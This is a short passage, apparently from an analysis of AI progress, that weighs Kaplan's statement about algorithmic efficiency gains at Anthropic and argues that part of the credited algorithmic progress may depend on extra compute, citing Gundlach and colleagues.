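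Kaplan knows the true figures for Anthropic's models, so his statement is strong evidence about that company, but outsiders can't calculate a rate from it. His statement also covers all gains from better methods, including gains from post-training, which studies of pretraining loss leave out. If new methods help mainly in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, part of the progress Kaplan attributes to algorithms could not have happened without more compute.
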